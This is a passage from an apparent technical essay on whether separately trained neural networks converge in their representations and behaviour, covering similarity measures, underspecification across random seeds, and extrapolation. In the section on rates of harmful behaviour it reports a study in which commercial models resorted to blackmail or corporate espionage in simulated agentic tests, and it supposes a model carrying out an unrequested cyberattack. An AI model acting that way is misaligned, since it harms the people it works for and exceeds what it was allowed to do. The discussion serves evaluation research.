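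Σ (weight in object 1) × (weight in object 2)

where the sum runs over the attributes that the objects share. Two objects with nine attributes out of ten in common will then be close in any good model, and two with only one in common will be far apart, as long as the weights do not vary too much. The exact distances do depend on the weights, so they can differ between models that have nearly the same neighbours.

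In support, they found that features extracted with sparse autoencoders often match better across image and language models than the raw activations do. They also compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found closer agreement on the more frequent ones. The pattern was consistent with an error proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the error. This suggests that models agree less about inputs that are rarer in their training data.

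Existing image and language models seem to disagree about the order of distances, not just their scale. After allowing for a simple linear conversion between two models' squared distances, Shi and colleagues found that a more flexible conversion that preserves order explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy. The rest comes from disagreement about the order. They do prove, in a small mathematical model, that two particular objectives lead to the same order of distances on different scales.

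### Similar representations and different answers

AI safety researchers want to know whether models with similar representations also reach their answers in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Among the 14 smaller models, average similarity (CKA) was 0.897 on problems that at most four of them solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. One would expect higher similarity on the problems more models solved if models become alike by learning to represent the world accurately.

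The result varies by subject. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 in misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that few methods lead to a correct answer in arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results. The scores are also uncalibrated and come from only about 200 problems in each group, which makes the chance level of CKA about five times as high as with 1,024 inputs. A change in effective dimension between easy and hard problems could explain part of the difference. Neighbour overlap, which is less open to this objection, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584).

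They found a much larger difference between layers. They split each model at the first layer whose activations predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so models seem much more alike in how they encode a question than in how they turn it into an answer. In middle layers, CKA was slightly higher between models that gave different answers (0.951) than between models that gave the same answer (0.906).

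They also tested whether models share information about correctness. A simple classifier trained on one model's activations predicted with 66 per cent accuracy whether another model would be right, barely better than the 62.9 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the corresponding directions from the activations, between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of the models' answers changed, depending on which problems they used. This is only modest evidence that models share information without using it, because the signal they removed was so weak.

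### Untrained networks as a baseline

The case for convergence usually rests on similarity between trained models, but Usama and Chang found that their 14 models were more similar to one another before training. Their average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, while neighbour overlap was 0.592 with random weights and 0.435 after training.

Shuffling the inputs does not detect this problem, because it shows only what score to expect when two representations are unrelated. Two untrained networks that read the same text are still related through that text, since passages with many words in common can produce similar activations even in a network with random weights. Very wide untrained networks also agree whatever their seeds, because the details of their individual weights average out. A high CKA between two trained language models is therefore poor evidence that they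 have learned the same thing, unless one also knows what the same models would have scored before training.

Usama and Chang go further and describe the similarity that remains after training as a residue of shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. The averages alone cannot establish this, because trained models may be similar in a different way from untrained ones. Suppose that two untrained models both group medical reports by length, and that after training both group them by diagnosis, though less consistently. Their CKA falls, even though training has given them a new similarity. To find such cases, one could test the models on reports that describe the same illness in completely different words. Untrained models would not be expected to place these reports close together, so if two trained models both do, they learned to do so in training.

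A different measure can also change the result of the comparison. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared two small language models of different design, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, before and after training.

| Measure, middle layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

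Training almost eliminated the similarity measured by CKA but at least tripled the similarity measured by neighbour overlap. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the fall in CKA to a few very large activations that dominate the score in trained models, the kind of values that Huh and co-authors clipped. The evidence is weak because it covers one pair of models and 24 pairs of concepts, and because Cárdenas Piepereit relied on AI agents for the experiments, analysis and drafting. Still, it conflicts with the fall in neighbour overlap that Usama and Chang report, so the effect of training on neighbour overlap is not settled.

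The untrained baseline also probably matters less when comparing an image model with a language model than when comparing two language models. With random weights, an image model should preserve similarities between pixels, while a language model should preserve similarities between words. A red bus and a red barn may have similar pixels, but their captions have little in common. High agreement between the untrained models would therefore be surprising, though it would need to be measured. Because the Platonic hypothesis is about how agreement grows with scale, a full test would need an untrained baseline for every model size.

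### Learning dynamics with two fitted constants

Most work on convergence compares trained networks. Van Rossem and Saxe (2024, *When Representations Align*) instead tried to derive how representations change during training without specifying the architecture. They split a network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns an input x into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into an output. They assume only that both are smooth and flexible enough to change freely during training.

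When the representations of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are close together, a linear approximation to the encoder and decoder is enough. Gradient descent on this approximation gives equations for three quantities: the distance between the representations, the distance between the predicted outputs, and how well the difference between the predicted outputs matches the difference between the target outputs, y₁ and y₂. The architecture affects these equations only through two constants, the effective learning rates of the encoder (1/τ_h) and the decoder (1/τ_y).

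When the initial weights are small, the distance d between the two representations ends up at

d² = √(τ_y/τ_h) × |x₂ − x₁| × |y₂ − y₁|

The representations of two X-rays with the same diagnosis merge, since |y₂ − y₁| is zero, and those of two X-rays with different diagnoses move apart. A smooth decoder cannot give nearby representations very different outputs, so the network can reduce its error quickly by moving the representations. When the initial weights are large, the two representations start far apart, so the decoder can learn each output separately, and the final distance between them depends mainly on the random starting point.

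van Rossem and Saxe trained a 20-layer network on two data points, then repeated this with different activation functions and patterns of connection. After they had fitted the two constants for each network, the theory matched all three curves well. They also fitted the constants at one choice of input and output distances and used them to predict the final distance for others. This is a real prediction for new conditions, although of a very simple kind.

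The theory fails at very large initial weights, because the straight-line approximation doesn't hold when representations start far apart. In the 20-layer network, it works only in the later layers. It also fails for a two-layer network on a task with four inputs and two possible outputs. The theory predicts that the representations of both pairs of inputs with equal outputs will merge, but the network merged only one pair, probably because it is not flexible enough. On the first 100 images of handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and measured distances was 0.70, or 0.51 without the pairs that showed the same digit. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger datasets.

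The two constants are a little like the two scale factors that make the magnetisation curves of different magnets coincide. Physicists can derive which details of a magnet have no effect on the rescaled curves, but van Rossem and Saxe assume that a flexible architecture affects the representations only through the two constants. Their formula also contains the distances between inputs and between outputs, so representations agree across architectures because the training data are the same.

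### Neighbour overlap compared with a critical exponent

More capable image and language models match more closely in which inputs they represent as neighbours. This is the best-supported form of convergence, and it holds across many models and under the shuffling test. The match in distances is weaker, and whether it grows with scale is unresolved.

Unlike a critical exponent, neighbour overlap has no standard value that different experiments could confirm. It depends on k, the number of test inputs, the layers compared and whether the researcher clips extreme activations. No theory predicts what value it should approach as models grow. It might approach 1, or it might level off well below 1 because a caption leaves out much of what a picture shows.

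Agreement is also closer in physics than in machine learning. The Ising models that Blöte and colleagues simulated had the same exponent to within about one part in 2,500, despite their different interactions. Across 16,384 captioned images, a typical image network and language model shared, on average, less than 1% of each example's ten nearest neighbours.

A physicist can predict β for an untested magnet from its universality class, but a researcher has to run two untested networks to find their neighbour overlap. Because the overlap is stable at constant k/n, she can then estimate it for a larger sample of the same kind of images, but not for a different kind.

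## Why models that agree in training can differ outside it

Two networks that agree closely on one kind of image may agree much less on another. The reason is easiest to see in a model small enough that we can work out its training exactly.

### A model with one undetermined direction

The model predicts a number y from two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ be the amount of fluid in a patient's lung and y the severity of the illness, which always equals x₁ in suitable units. The second input, x₂, is the scanner's power setting. At the hospital that supplies the training data, staff increase the power in exact proportion to the fluid, so x₂ = x₁ in every example. All three quantities are measured relative to their averages, so they can be negative.

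On these data the prediction is (w₁ + w₂)x₁. If we choose units in which x₁² averages 1, the mean squared error is

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

L has the same slope in both weights, so each step of gradient descent subtracts the same amount from each, 2η(w₁ + w₂ − 1). With a step size η of 0.05, the distance of the sum from 1 shrinks by a fifth per step, and after 50 steps it is about 1/70,000 of its starting value. The difference d = w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run therefore ends with

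w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2

where d is whatever the random initial weights made it. Every run is perfect on the training data, and on any held-out patients from the same hospital.

At a second hospital, staff do the reverse, so x₂ = −x₁. The model then predicts (w₁ − w₂)x₁, or d·x₁. A run that started with d = 0.3 predicts 0.3x₁. One that started with d = −0.2 predicts −0.2x₁, which makes sicker patients appear healthier. Only a run with d = 1 would be right. The table also covers two hospitals in between.

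| Scanner setting | Prediction if d = 0.3 | Prediction if d = −0.2 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = x₁ (training) | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ = 0.9x₁ | 0.965x₁ | 0.94x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ = 0 | 0.65x₁ | 0.4x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ = −x₁ | 0.3x₁ | −0.2x₁ | x₁ |

Physicists sort directions into relevant and irrelevant ones by what each coarse-graining step does to them. A training step is not coarse-graining, but we can sort a network's directions similarly, by what each training step does to them. Here, training shrinks the error in w₁ + w₂ and leaves d unchanged. This doesn't tell us whether d affects the model's average error. At the first hospital d has no effect on it, but at the second the average error is (1 − d)².

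Whether a detail matters also depends on the quantity being measured. Suppose doctors at the second hospital use only the sign of the prediction, to pick out patients who are sicker than average. The run with d = 0.3 is then always right and the run with d = −0.2 always wrong, but raising d from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change which patients are picked. So a detail of a network can be called irrelevant only for a specified observable and distribution. The same is true of a magnet that is about to cross over to another universality class, except that physicists have a list of the directions that could cause the crossover.

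A small penalty on large weights would shrink d almost to zero, and all runs would then agree at every hospital. At the second hospital, they would all predict about zero, which is wrong for nearly every patient.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this condition its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which every well-trained model has the same defect because that defect lowers error on the training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous, and a model can lower its error on such photographs by using the marks. In an underspecified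 problem, some of the equally good models would have worked in the new conditions, but nothing in the procedure selects them.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days on average, so early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data determine only this rate, not β and D separately. An infection with β = 0.3 and D = 5 grows by about 10 per cent a day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. Without intervention, the first has about 6 per cent of the population infected at its peak and the second about 30 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which they started the fit.

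Genetic data come close to the scanner example, in which two inputs are exactly equal. Many genetic variants are nearly always inherited together, so researchers who predict a trait keep one variant from each such cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters. The predictors did about equally well on held-out British patients, but their accuracy varied far more on patients whom the dataset classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the predictors' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

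For neural networks, they changed only the random seed. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on 300 million images. They tested both on damaged versions of ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies.

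| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet, contrast altered | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The averages fell because all the copies did worse. Underspecification shows up in the differences between copies, whose scores have standard deviations up to 24 times as large on damaged images as on undamaged ones. The scores on undamaged images gave little or no indication of which copies would do best on damaged ones. On ObjectNet, the copies had similar accuracies but often gave different answers for the same picture. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

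The effects were smaller for medical images. Ten models that detect eye disease, which differed only in the seed of their last training stage, varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. For ten models that classify skin disease, accuracy also varied between skin types, but for most types the variation could have been due to chance.

Differences between seeds also make it harder to tell which of two designs is better. If the seed moves each model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between two equally good models has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, however many patients the test includes. Simulations by Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, suggest that medical researchers would then need a lead of more than 3 points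 to be confident that one design is better. The 1-point figure comes from studies with small test sets, and Sanchez and colleagues expect it to be lower on larger ones.

### A hundred copies of one language model

In the best-known language example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

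The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on held-out examples, and two copies gave the same label 93.1 per cent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs designed to catch a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, though both sentences use the same words. The copies' accuracy on pairs like this ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

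The copies behaved fairly consistently in five of the test's six categories. Nearly all the variation came from the category where the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. A model can do well on the training data by treating shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other, much as the linear model can use the scanner setting. Because this shortcut seldom causes errors on the training data, the seed influences how much a copy relies on it.

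D'Amour and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on gender stereotypes to quite different degrees. They pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. They measured reliance on stereotypes by the correlation between a model's tendency to link "she" or "he" with a profession and the actual share of women in that profession. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

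### Seeds in recent language models

In newer work on pretraining, average scores vary little between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five runs of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. At each size, accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had briefly jumped during training. Simple classifiers were also about equally good at extracting grammatical information from the representations of different runs.

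The runs agreed much less on their answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means two runs pick the same option 62.5 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from small models guessing on questions they cannot answer.

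A model's score on a particular task can also be less stable across seeds than its average score. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text. This raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points in each of three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. When researchers fine-tune a model for a particular task, scores can vary widely even on familiar data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance of accuracy over five seeds reached 18 on one task, a standard deviation of more than 4 points.

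In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on strings that state geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The strings never gave a city's coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, predicting the angle between two lines that each join two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples combined cities from both groups.

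The models' losses after pretraining were within 5 per cent of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A low loss only weakly predicted success on that test. Two of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 that did best, about as many as a random choice would give. Accuracy on unmixed questions was little better as a predictor, since the typical model answered 89 per cent of them correctly.

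To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two unsuccessful models to imitate a successful one. When the models copied its internal activations on ordinary pretraining text, their accuracy on the mixed test after fine-tuning rose to 0.27 and 0.28. When they copied its outputs, their accuracy stayed at about 0.07, even though they predicted the same next character as the successful model slightly more often than before. Two models can give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what they can learn next. Similarly, d does not affect the linear model's outputs as long as x₂ matches x₁.

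The setting is artificial and the models are tiny, but copying activations also helped in Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions that take two steps of reasoning rose from 0.256 to 0.403. Developers commonly adapt one pretrained model to many uses, so a difference of this kind could affect all those uses.

### Runs that split into two groups

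In the linear example, d can take any value, so the runs spread out evenly, but real runs sometimes form two clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes evidence that the successful and unsuccessful copies in the BERT experiment lie in separate valleys of the training loss.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied such splits in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training each model with 80 or more seeds. In one experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. English moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can bark does sleep" becomes "does the dog that can bark sleep?". A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary, "can". Every question in the training data fitted both rules, while other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other.

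When 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the English rule, models with three layers correctly answered about 70 per cent of the test questions that separate the rules. Most models with six layers answered all of them correctly, and some answered none correctly. The larger models applied a rule more consistently but did not all learn the same one, so in this case greater capacity made the runs differ more.

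In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the half-billion-weight model from the Qwen2.5 family of language models. They replaced the final layers of each copy with random ones and trained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one cluster of copies scored nearly zero because they failed to give a valid option. The others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The split was not visible in the training loss, whose distribution across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

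Averages over a few seeds are misleading in such cases. If one run in ten lands in the failing cluster, three runs have a 73 per cent chance of missing it, and a researcher needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An average over runs from both clusters may not describe any actual model.

### Rates of harmful behaviour

Commercial models differ in their data, their size and the training that shapes how they respond to people, as well as their seeds. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) compared the behaviour of 16 such models in simulated settings. According to Fortune (2025), the models normally refused harmful requests, but sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when they could not reach their goals ethically. The researchers had deliberately limited the models' other options. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates between 65 and 96 per cent for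 leading models from the major companies in a test that included a conflict over goals.

Anthropic's researchers took the consistency across providers as a sign that the risk does not come from one company's methods. That is reasonable if the observable is whether a model ever blackmails anyone in such a test, but less convincing if it is how often. A model that blackmails in 96 per cent of runs refrains in 4 out of 100, while one that blackmails in 65 per cent refrains in 35, nearly nine times as many.

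Suppose that a company's current model completes an unrequested simulated cyberattack in 5 per cent of runs, and its next model does so in 20 per cent. Someone who tested only the current model and assumed that the next one would behave the same way would underestimate the next model's rate by a factor of four.

The two rates alone would not be enough to identify a cause, because they include only completed attacks. A less skilful model would have a lower rate even if it attempted attacks just as often.

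### The claim that preferences converge

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported a result that seems to suggest convergence instead. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, and used each model's choices to give every outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses it. More capable models had more similar utilities. If this trend continued, one might hope to learn from today's models what later ones will favour.

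Critics doubt that such choices express stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the preferences of leading models in survey-style tests changed a good deal depending on how the questions were presented. Models that give similar answers under one format may therefore agree partly because they respond to that format in the same way.

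The trend with capability may also arise because larger models answer more consistently, even if their underlying preferences are no more alike. Suppose only half the variance in small models' measured utilities is stable, compared with 90 per cent for large models. If the stable parts have a correlation of 0.8 in both cases, the measured correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between small models and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 between large ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the questions in different forms and correct for each model's inconsistency.

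Even if models' utilities really did converge, the models could still behave differently. If two models' utilities have a correlation of 0.9, they still typically differ by about 0.45 standard deviations on a single outcome, which can be enough to change a close decision. Choosing between two written outcomes is also a different situation from being given tools and a task. Models may therefore come to give similar answers, on average, to questions about written outcomes and still differ a good deal in how often they resort to blackmail.

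### What more varied data can remove

Defenders of the analogy with physics can reply that underspecification belongs mainly to small models and narrow datasets. In the linear example they are partly right. A million more patients from the first hospital would leave d unchanged, but a few from the second would not. If they make up a share ε of the training data, the loss becomes

L = (1 − ε)(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ε(d − 1)²

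and training now pulls d towards 1, the correct value. The pull is weak if ε is small. With ε = 0.01 and the same step size as before, the distance of d from 1 shrinks by only 0.2 per cent per step. After 50 steps the sum of the weights is almost exactly right, but d has covered only a tenth of the distance. After 3,000 steps almost none of it is left.

Some of the evidence from real networks fits this explanation. At the mixture that split the smaller Qwen2.5 models into two clusters, all 80 copies of a version three times as large scored around chance or better, but the larger version also split when exam questions were scarcer. Copies of BiT disagreed with one another less than half as often as copies of ResNet-50, on both ordinary and unusual pictures. But the BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, which would by itself make them more alike.

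*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how model size affects the similarity between runs during training. It compares the probabilities that different runs of the Pythia models assign to the next word. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then drew apart as they began to use context. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest did not. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were still getting better at predicting the next word while they drew apart.

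The recovery was uneven. Runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended up less alike than before training. We would expect this if data remove a free direction only to the extent that they contain examples relevant to it. The largest model had only 410 million weights, so runs of much larger models may differ less on rare words, though some things will still be rare in their training data.

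The timing of the varied data also matters. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, then supplied the missing relations in a later stage of training. All 25 of these runs stayed in the failing range on the mixed test. If large models behave the same way, a developer who discovers a gap after pretraining may not be able to close it just by adding the missing examples.

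### How to tell whether enough directions are gone

Models can agree outside training even if training leaves some directions in the network free, as long as those directions have little effect on a chosen observable over a stated range of conditions. For the linear model, the observable might be the predicted severity, to within 10 per cent, and the range might be all scanner settings between −x₁ and x₁. The error is largest at x₂ = −x₁, where the prediction is d·x₁, so d must be between 0.9 and 1.1 in every run. No test at the first hospital could show whether d is in that range.

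The most direct check for a large network is to train it many times and compare the runs under the conditions of interest. If none of 60 runs fails a test, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of runs from the same procedure would fail it. Zhao and colleagues randomised only the final layers because, they note, training many large models from scratch is prohibitively expensive. This saves money but leaves out any variation that arises earlier in training.

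Ordinary runs may also reach only a few of the possible solutions, because training favours some over others. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) therefore train several models together. Each has to fit the data, but a penalty discourages any two from responding to the same changes in the input. In the linear example, two models would satisfy this requirement if one had w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 and the other had w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The first relies only on the fluid and the second only on the scanner. In an experiment with questions about photographs, the method produced three models that gave the same answers on most of the data but relied on different parts of the picture.

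If a thorough search of this kind found no well-fitting models that disagreed under the new conditions, that would be better evidence than agreement between ordinary seeds, but not proof, since the search could miss some. The method also needs unlabelled examples that resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing roughly what the second hospital's images look like. Without such examples, the search could be wasted on changes that never occur in practice, such as altering isolated pixels.

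Another approach is to leave the free directions in place and identify the inputs on which they matter. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, from one image model's representation of a picture, how far other models would agree about the picture's nearest neighbours. Predicted and actual agreement correlated at 0.71 to 0.75 for the first three models they tried. A hospital could use such predictions to send doubtful images to a radiologist. However, the models came from different makers, so it is not clear whether the method would detect differences between models that vary only in their random seed. It also cannot detect a mistake that all the models share.

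The strongest evidence would be a successful prediction of the spread between runs. In the linear example, someone who knows the range of initial values, the share of patients from the second hospital and the number of training steps can calculate how much d still varies between runs, and therefore how much the runs will disagree at an untested third hospital. No one has a comparable formula for large networks, so developers have to measure the spread again for each new kind of input.

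## Models that agree outside their training data, rightly or wrongly

Separately trained models sometimes agree on inputs unlike anything in their training data. They may have learned something that still holds for those inputs, but they may also share a mistake or have lost the information that distinguishes one input from another. Measured agreement can be high in all three cases.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

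Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, others take the positions of its atoms, and a few are general language models. Many of the position-based models predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms. The researchers drew 50,000 structures from each of several collections and compared the models' last hidden layers.

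For familiar inputs, they used OMat24, a materials dataset that many of the models had trained on. The better a model predicted energy, the closer its representation was to that of the best model, UMA Medium. Weak models bore little resemblance to one another. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more similar to OMat24-trained models with a different architecture, EqV2, than to an eSEN model trained on another dataset.

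Some of this convergence is unavoidable, because the last hidden layer feeds the energy prediction, so any two models that predict energy well must carry information about it in that layer. The similarity found on small molecules from the QM9 dataset is harder to explain this way. Models that take strings as input resembled models that take atomic positions, and the similarity exceeded the highest values that earlier work had found between image and language models. A string does not list positions, but these molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string almost determines the positions, and both kinds of model seem to have learned the same chemistry.

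Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar molecules from OMol25, which are larger, more complex and often far from their resting shapes. Nearly all the models did poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and now grouped by architecture instead of training data. The researchers conclude that the models had collapsed onto a shared, incomplete description of the molecules.

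The measure behind this finding is called information imbalance. To compare model A with model B, take each structure's nearest neighbour in A and look up its rank among that structure's neighbours in B. With N structures,

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B

The imbalance is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are also very near in B, and about 1 if the representations are unrelated. For the unfamiliar molecules, it was low in both directions for most pairs of models. But with 50,000 structures, the imbalance is only 0.02 if the nearest neighbour in A typically ranks 500th in B, even though the two models may share none of their 25 nearest neighbours. A measure of agreement based on those 25 neighbours was lower for the unfamiliar molecules than for the familiar materials. The models agreed more about the broad arrangement of the molecules and less about which ones are most alike.

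That partly reconciles the result with the view of Bangachev and colleagues that one can hardly expect meaningful alignment on inputs far outside the training distribution. Alignment on fine distinctions did fall, but a coarse similarity remained or even grew.

Low imbalance shows only that two representations contain the same information, which could be rich or poor. The evidence that it is poor is the models' bad performance, but the researchers plot the larger energy errors structure by structure for only one model. The molecules were also familiar to some models, since UMA had trained on OMol25 and several others had trained on different collections of molecules.

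Models sometimes agreed outside their training data without collapsing. Many of the models that predict energies for QM9's small molecules had trained only on materials, and here too the models with smaller errors were more similar to the best one. An exception was MACE-OFF, which had trained on molecules and predicted their energies well but was not very similar to the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a representation that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, noting that the best model's family does better than MACE-OFF on a more varied benchmark. That is plausible, but a single exception isn't enough to rule out that more than one good representation exists.

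### Architecture matters more away from the data

This pattern is the reverse of universality, in which differences in what systems are made of stop mattering. In the scientific models, training data had largely overridden the differences in architecture, but only for inputs like the training data. On unfamiliar molecules, the data no longer constrained the representations, and architecture mattered again. A researcher who compared the models only on familiar materials would have concluded that architecture was irrelevant, and she would have been wrong about the unfamiliar inputs she needed predictions for.

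Architecture might play the part that symmetry plays in a magnet, with each design defining its own universality class. The idea is worth testing, but someone would have to say in advance which features of a design decide the class. Architecture may also be the wrong category, because similarity that seems to come from a network's layout can also come from its training objective. Some designs guarantee that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. One version of a model called Orb V3 has no such guarantee, but it was trained with a penalty that encourages the same behaviour. On QM9, its representation closely resembled those of designs with the guarantee, while that of a version trained without the penalty resembled them much less.

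### Drift towards a constant

A similar collapse can happen in a network's outputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, most of them images and one text. As the test inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to approach a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data.

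They measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a weak classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier always succeeds. This score could serve as the missing measure of distance between two hospitals' images, and it can be computed without diagnoses. But it does not show which differences matter, since a harmless caption in the corner of every image from only one hospital could bring the score to 1.

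The drift occurs because the weights learn to respond mainly to the few directions along which training inputs produce activations. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that partly miss these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving the contribution of the biases, which do not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues measured both effects in small image networks and proved related results for a simplified class of ReLU networks.

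An invented case illustrates the effect on agreement. Suppose 10 per cent of the training patients have pneumonia, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Two models each compute log-odds of −2.2 + sz, where z is the evidence the model finds in the image and s is 1 on familiar images and smaller on unfamiliar ones. For one sick patient, the first model has z = 4 and the second has z = 6.

| Signal strength s | First model | Second model |
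|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 17% |

At s = 0.1 the models nearly agree, but on a probability that is far too low. The difference between their log-odds has shrunk to a tenth of its original size, much as the difference between two materials shrinks under coarse-graining. The difference in log-odds between a sick patient and a healthy one, however, has shrunk by the same factor. Similarly, runs of the linear model that start with both weights at zero all predict average severity for every patient at the second hospital.

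Such a constant can still be useful if the designer makes it a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues set a reward of 1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained a model to predict the reward of each choice. For a model that can't see the image, the average reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the constant solution is to abstain. As the images became noisier, the model abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier, which has no option to abstain, kept naming classes. Models that all abstain agree on a sensible action, though they have learned nothing about the image.

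Kang and colleagues do not know exactly when the drift occurs, and they found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to mislead a model. These inputs often mislead other, separately trained models too.

### Networks that continue their last slope

Some networks' outputs diverge instead of settling on a constant. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, explain when each happens. Classifiers that output probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and many networks rescale their activations, which keeps them bounded. If a network has no such rescaling and predicts an unbounded number from a few inputs, its output can keep rising or falling forever.

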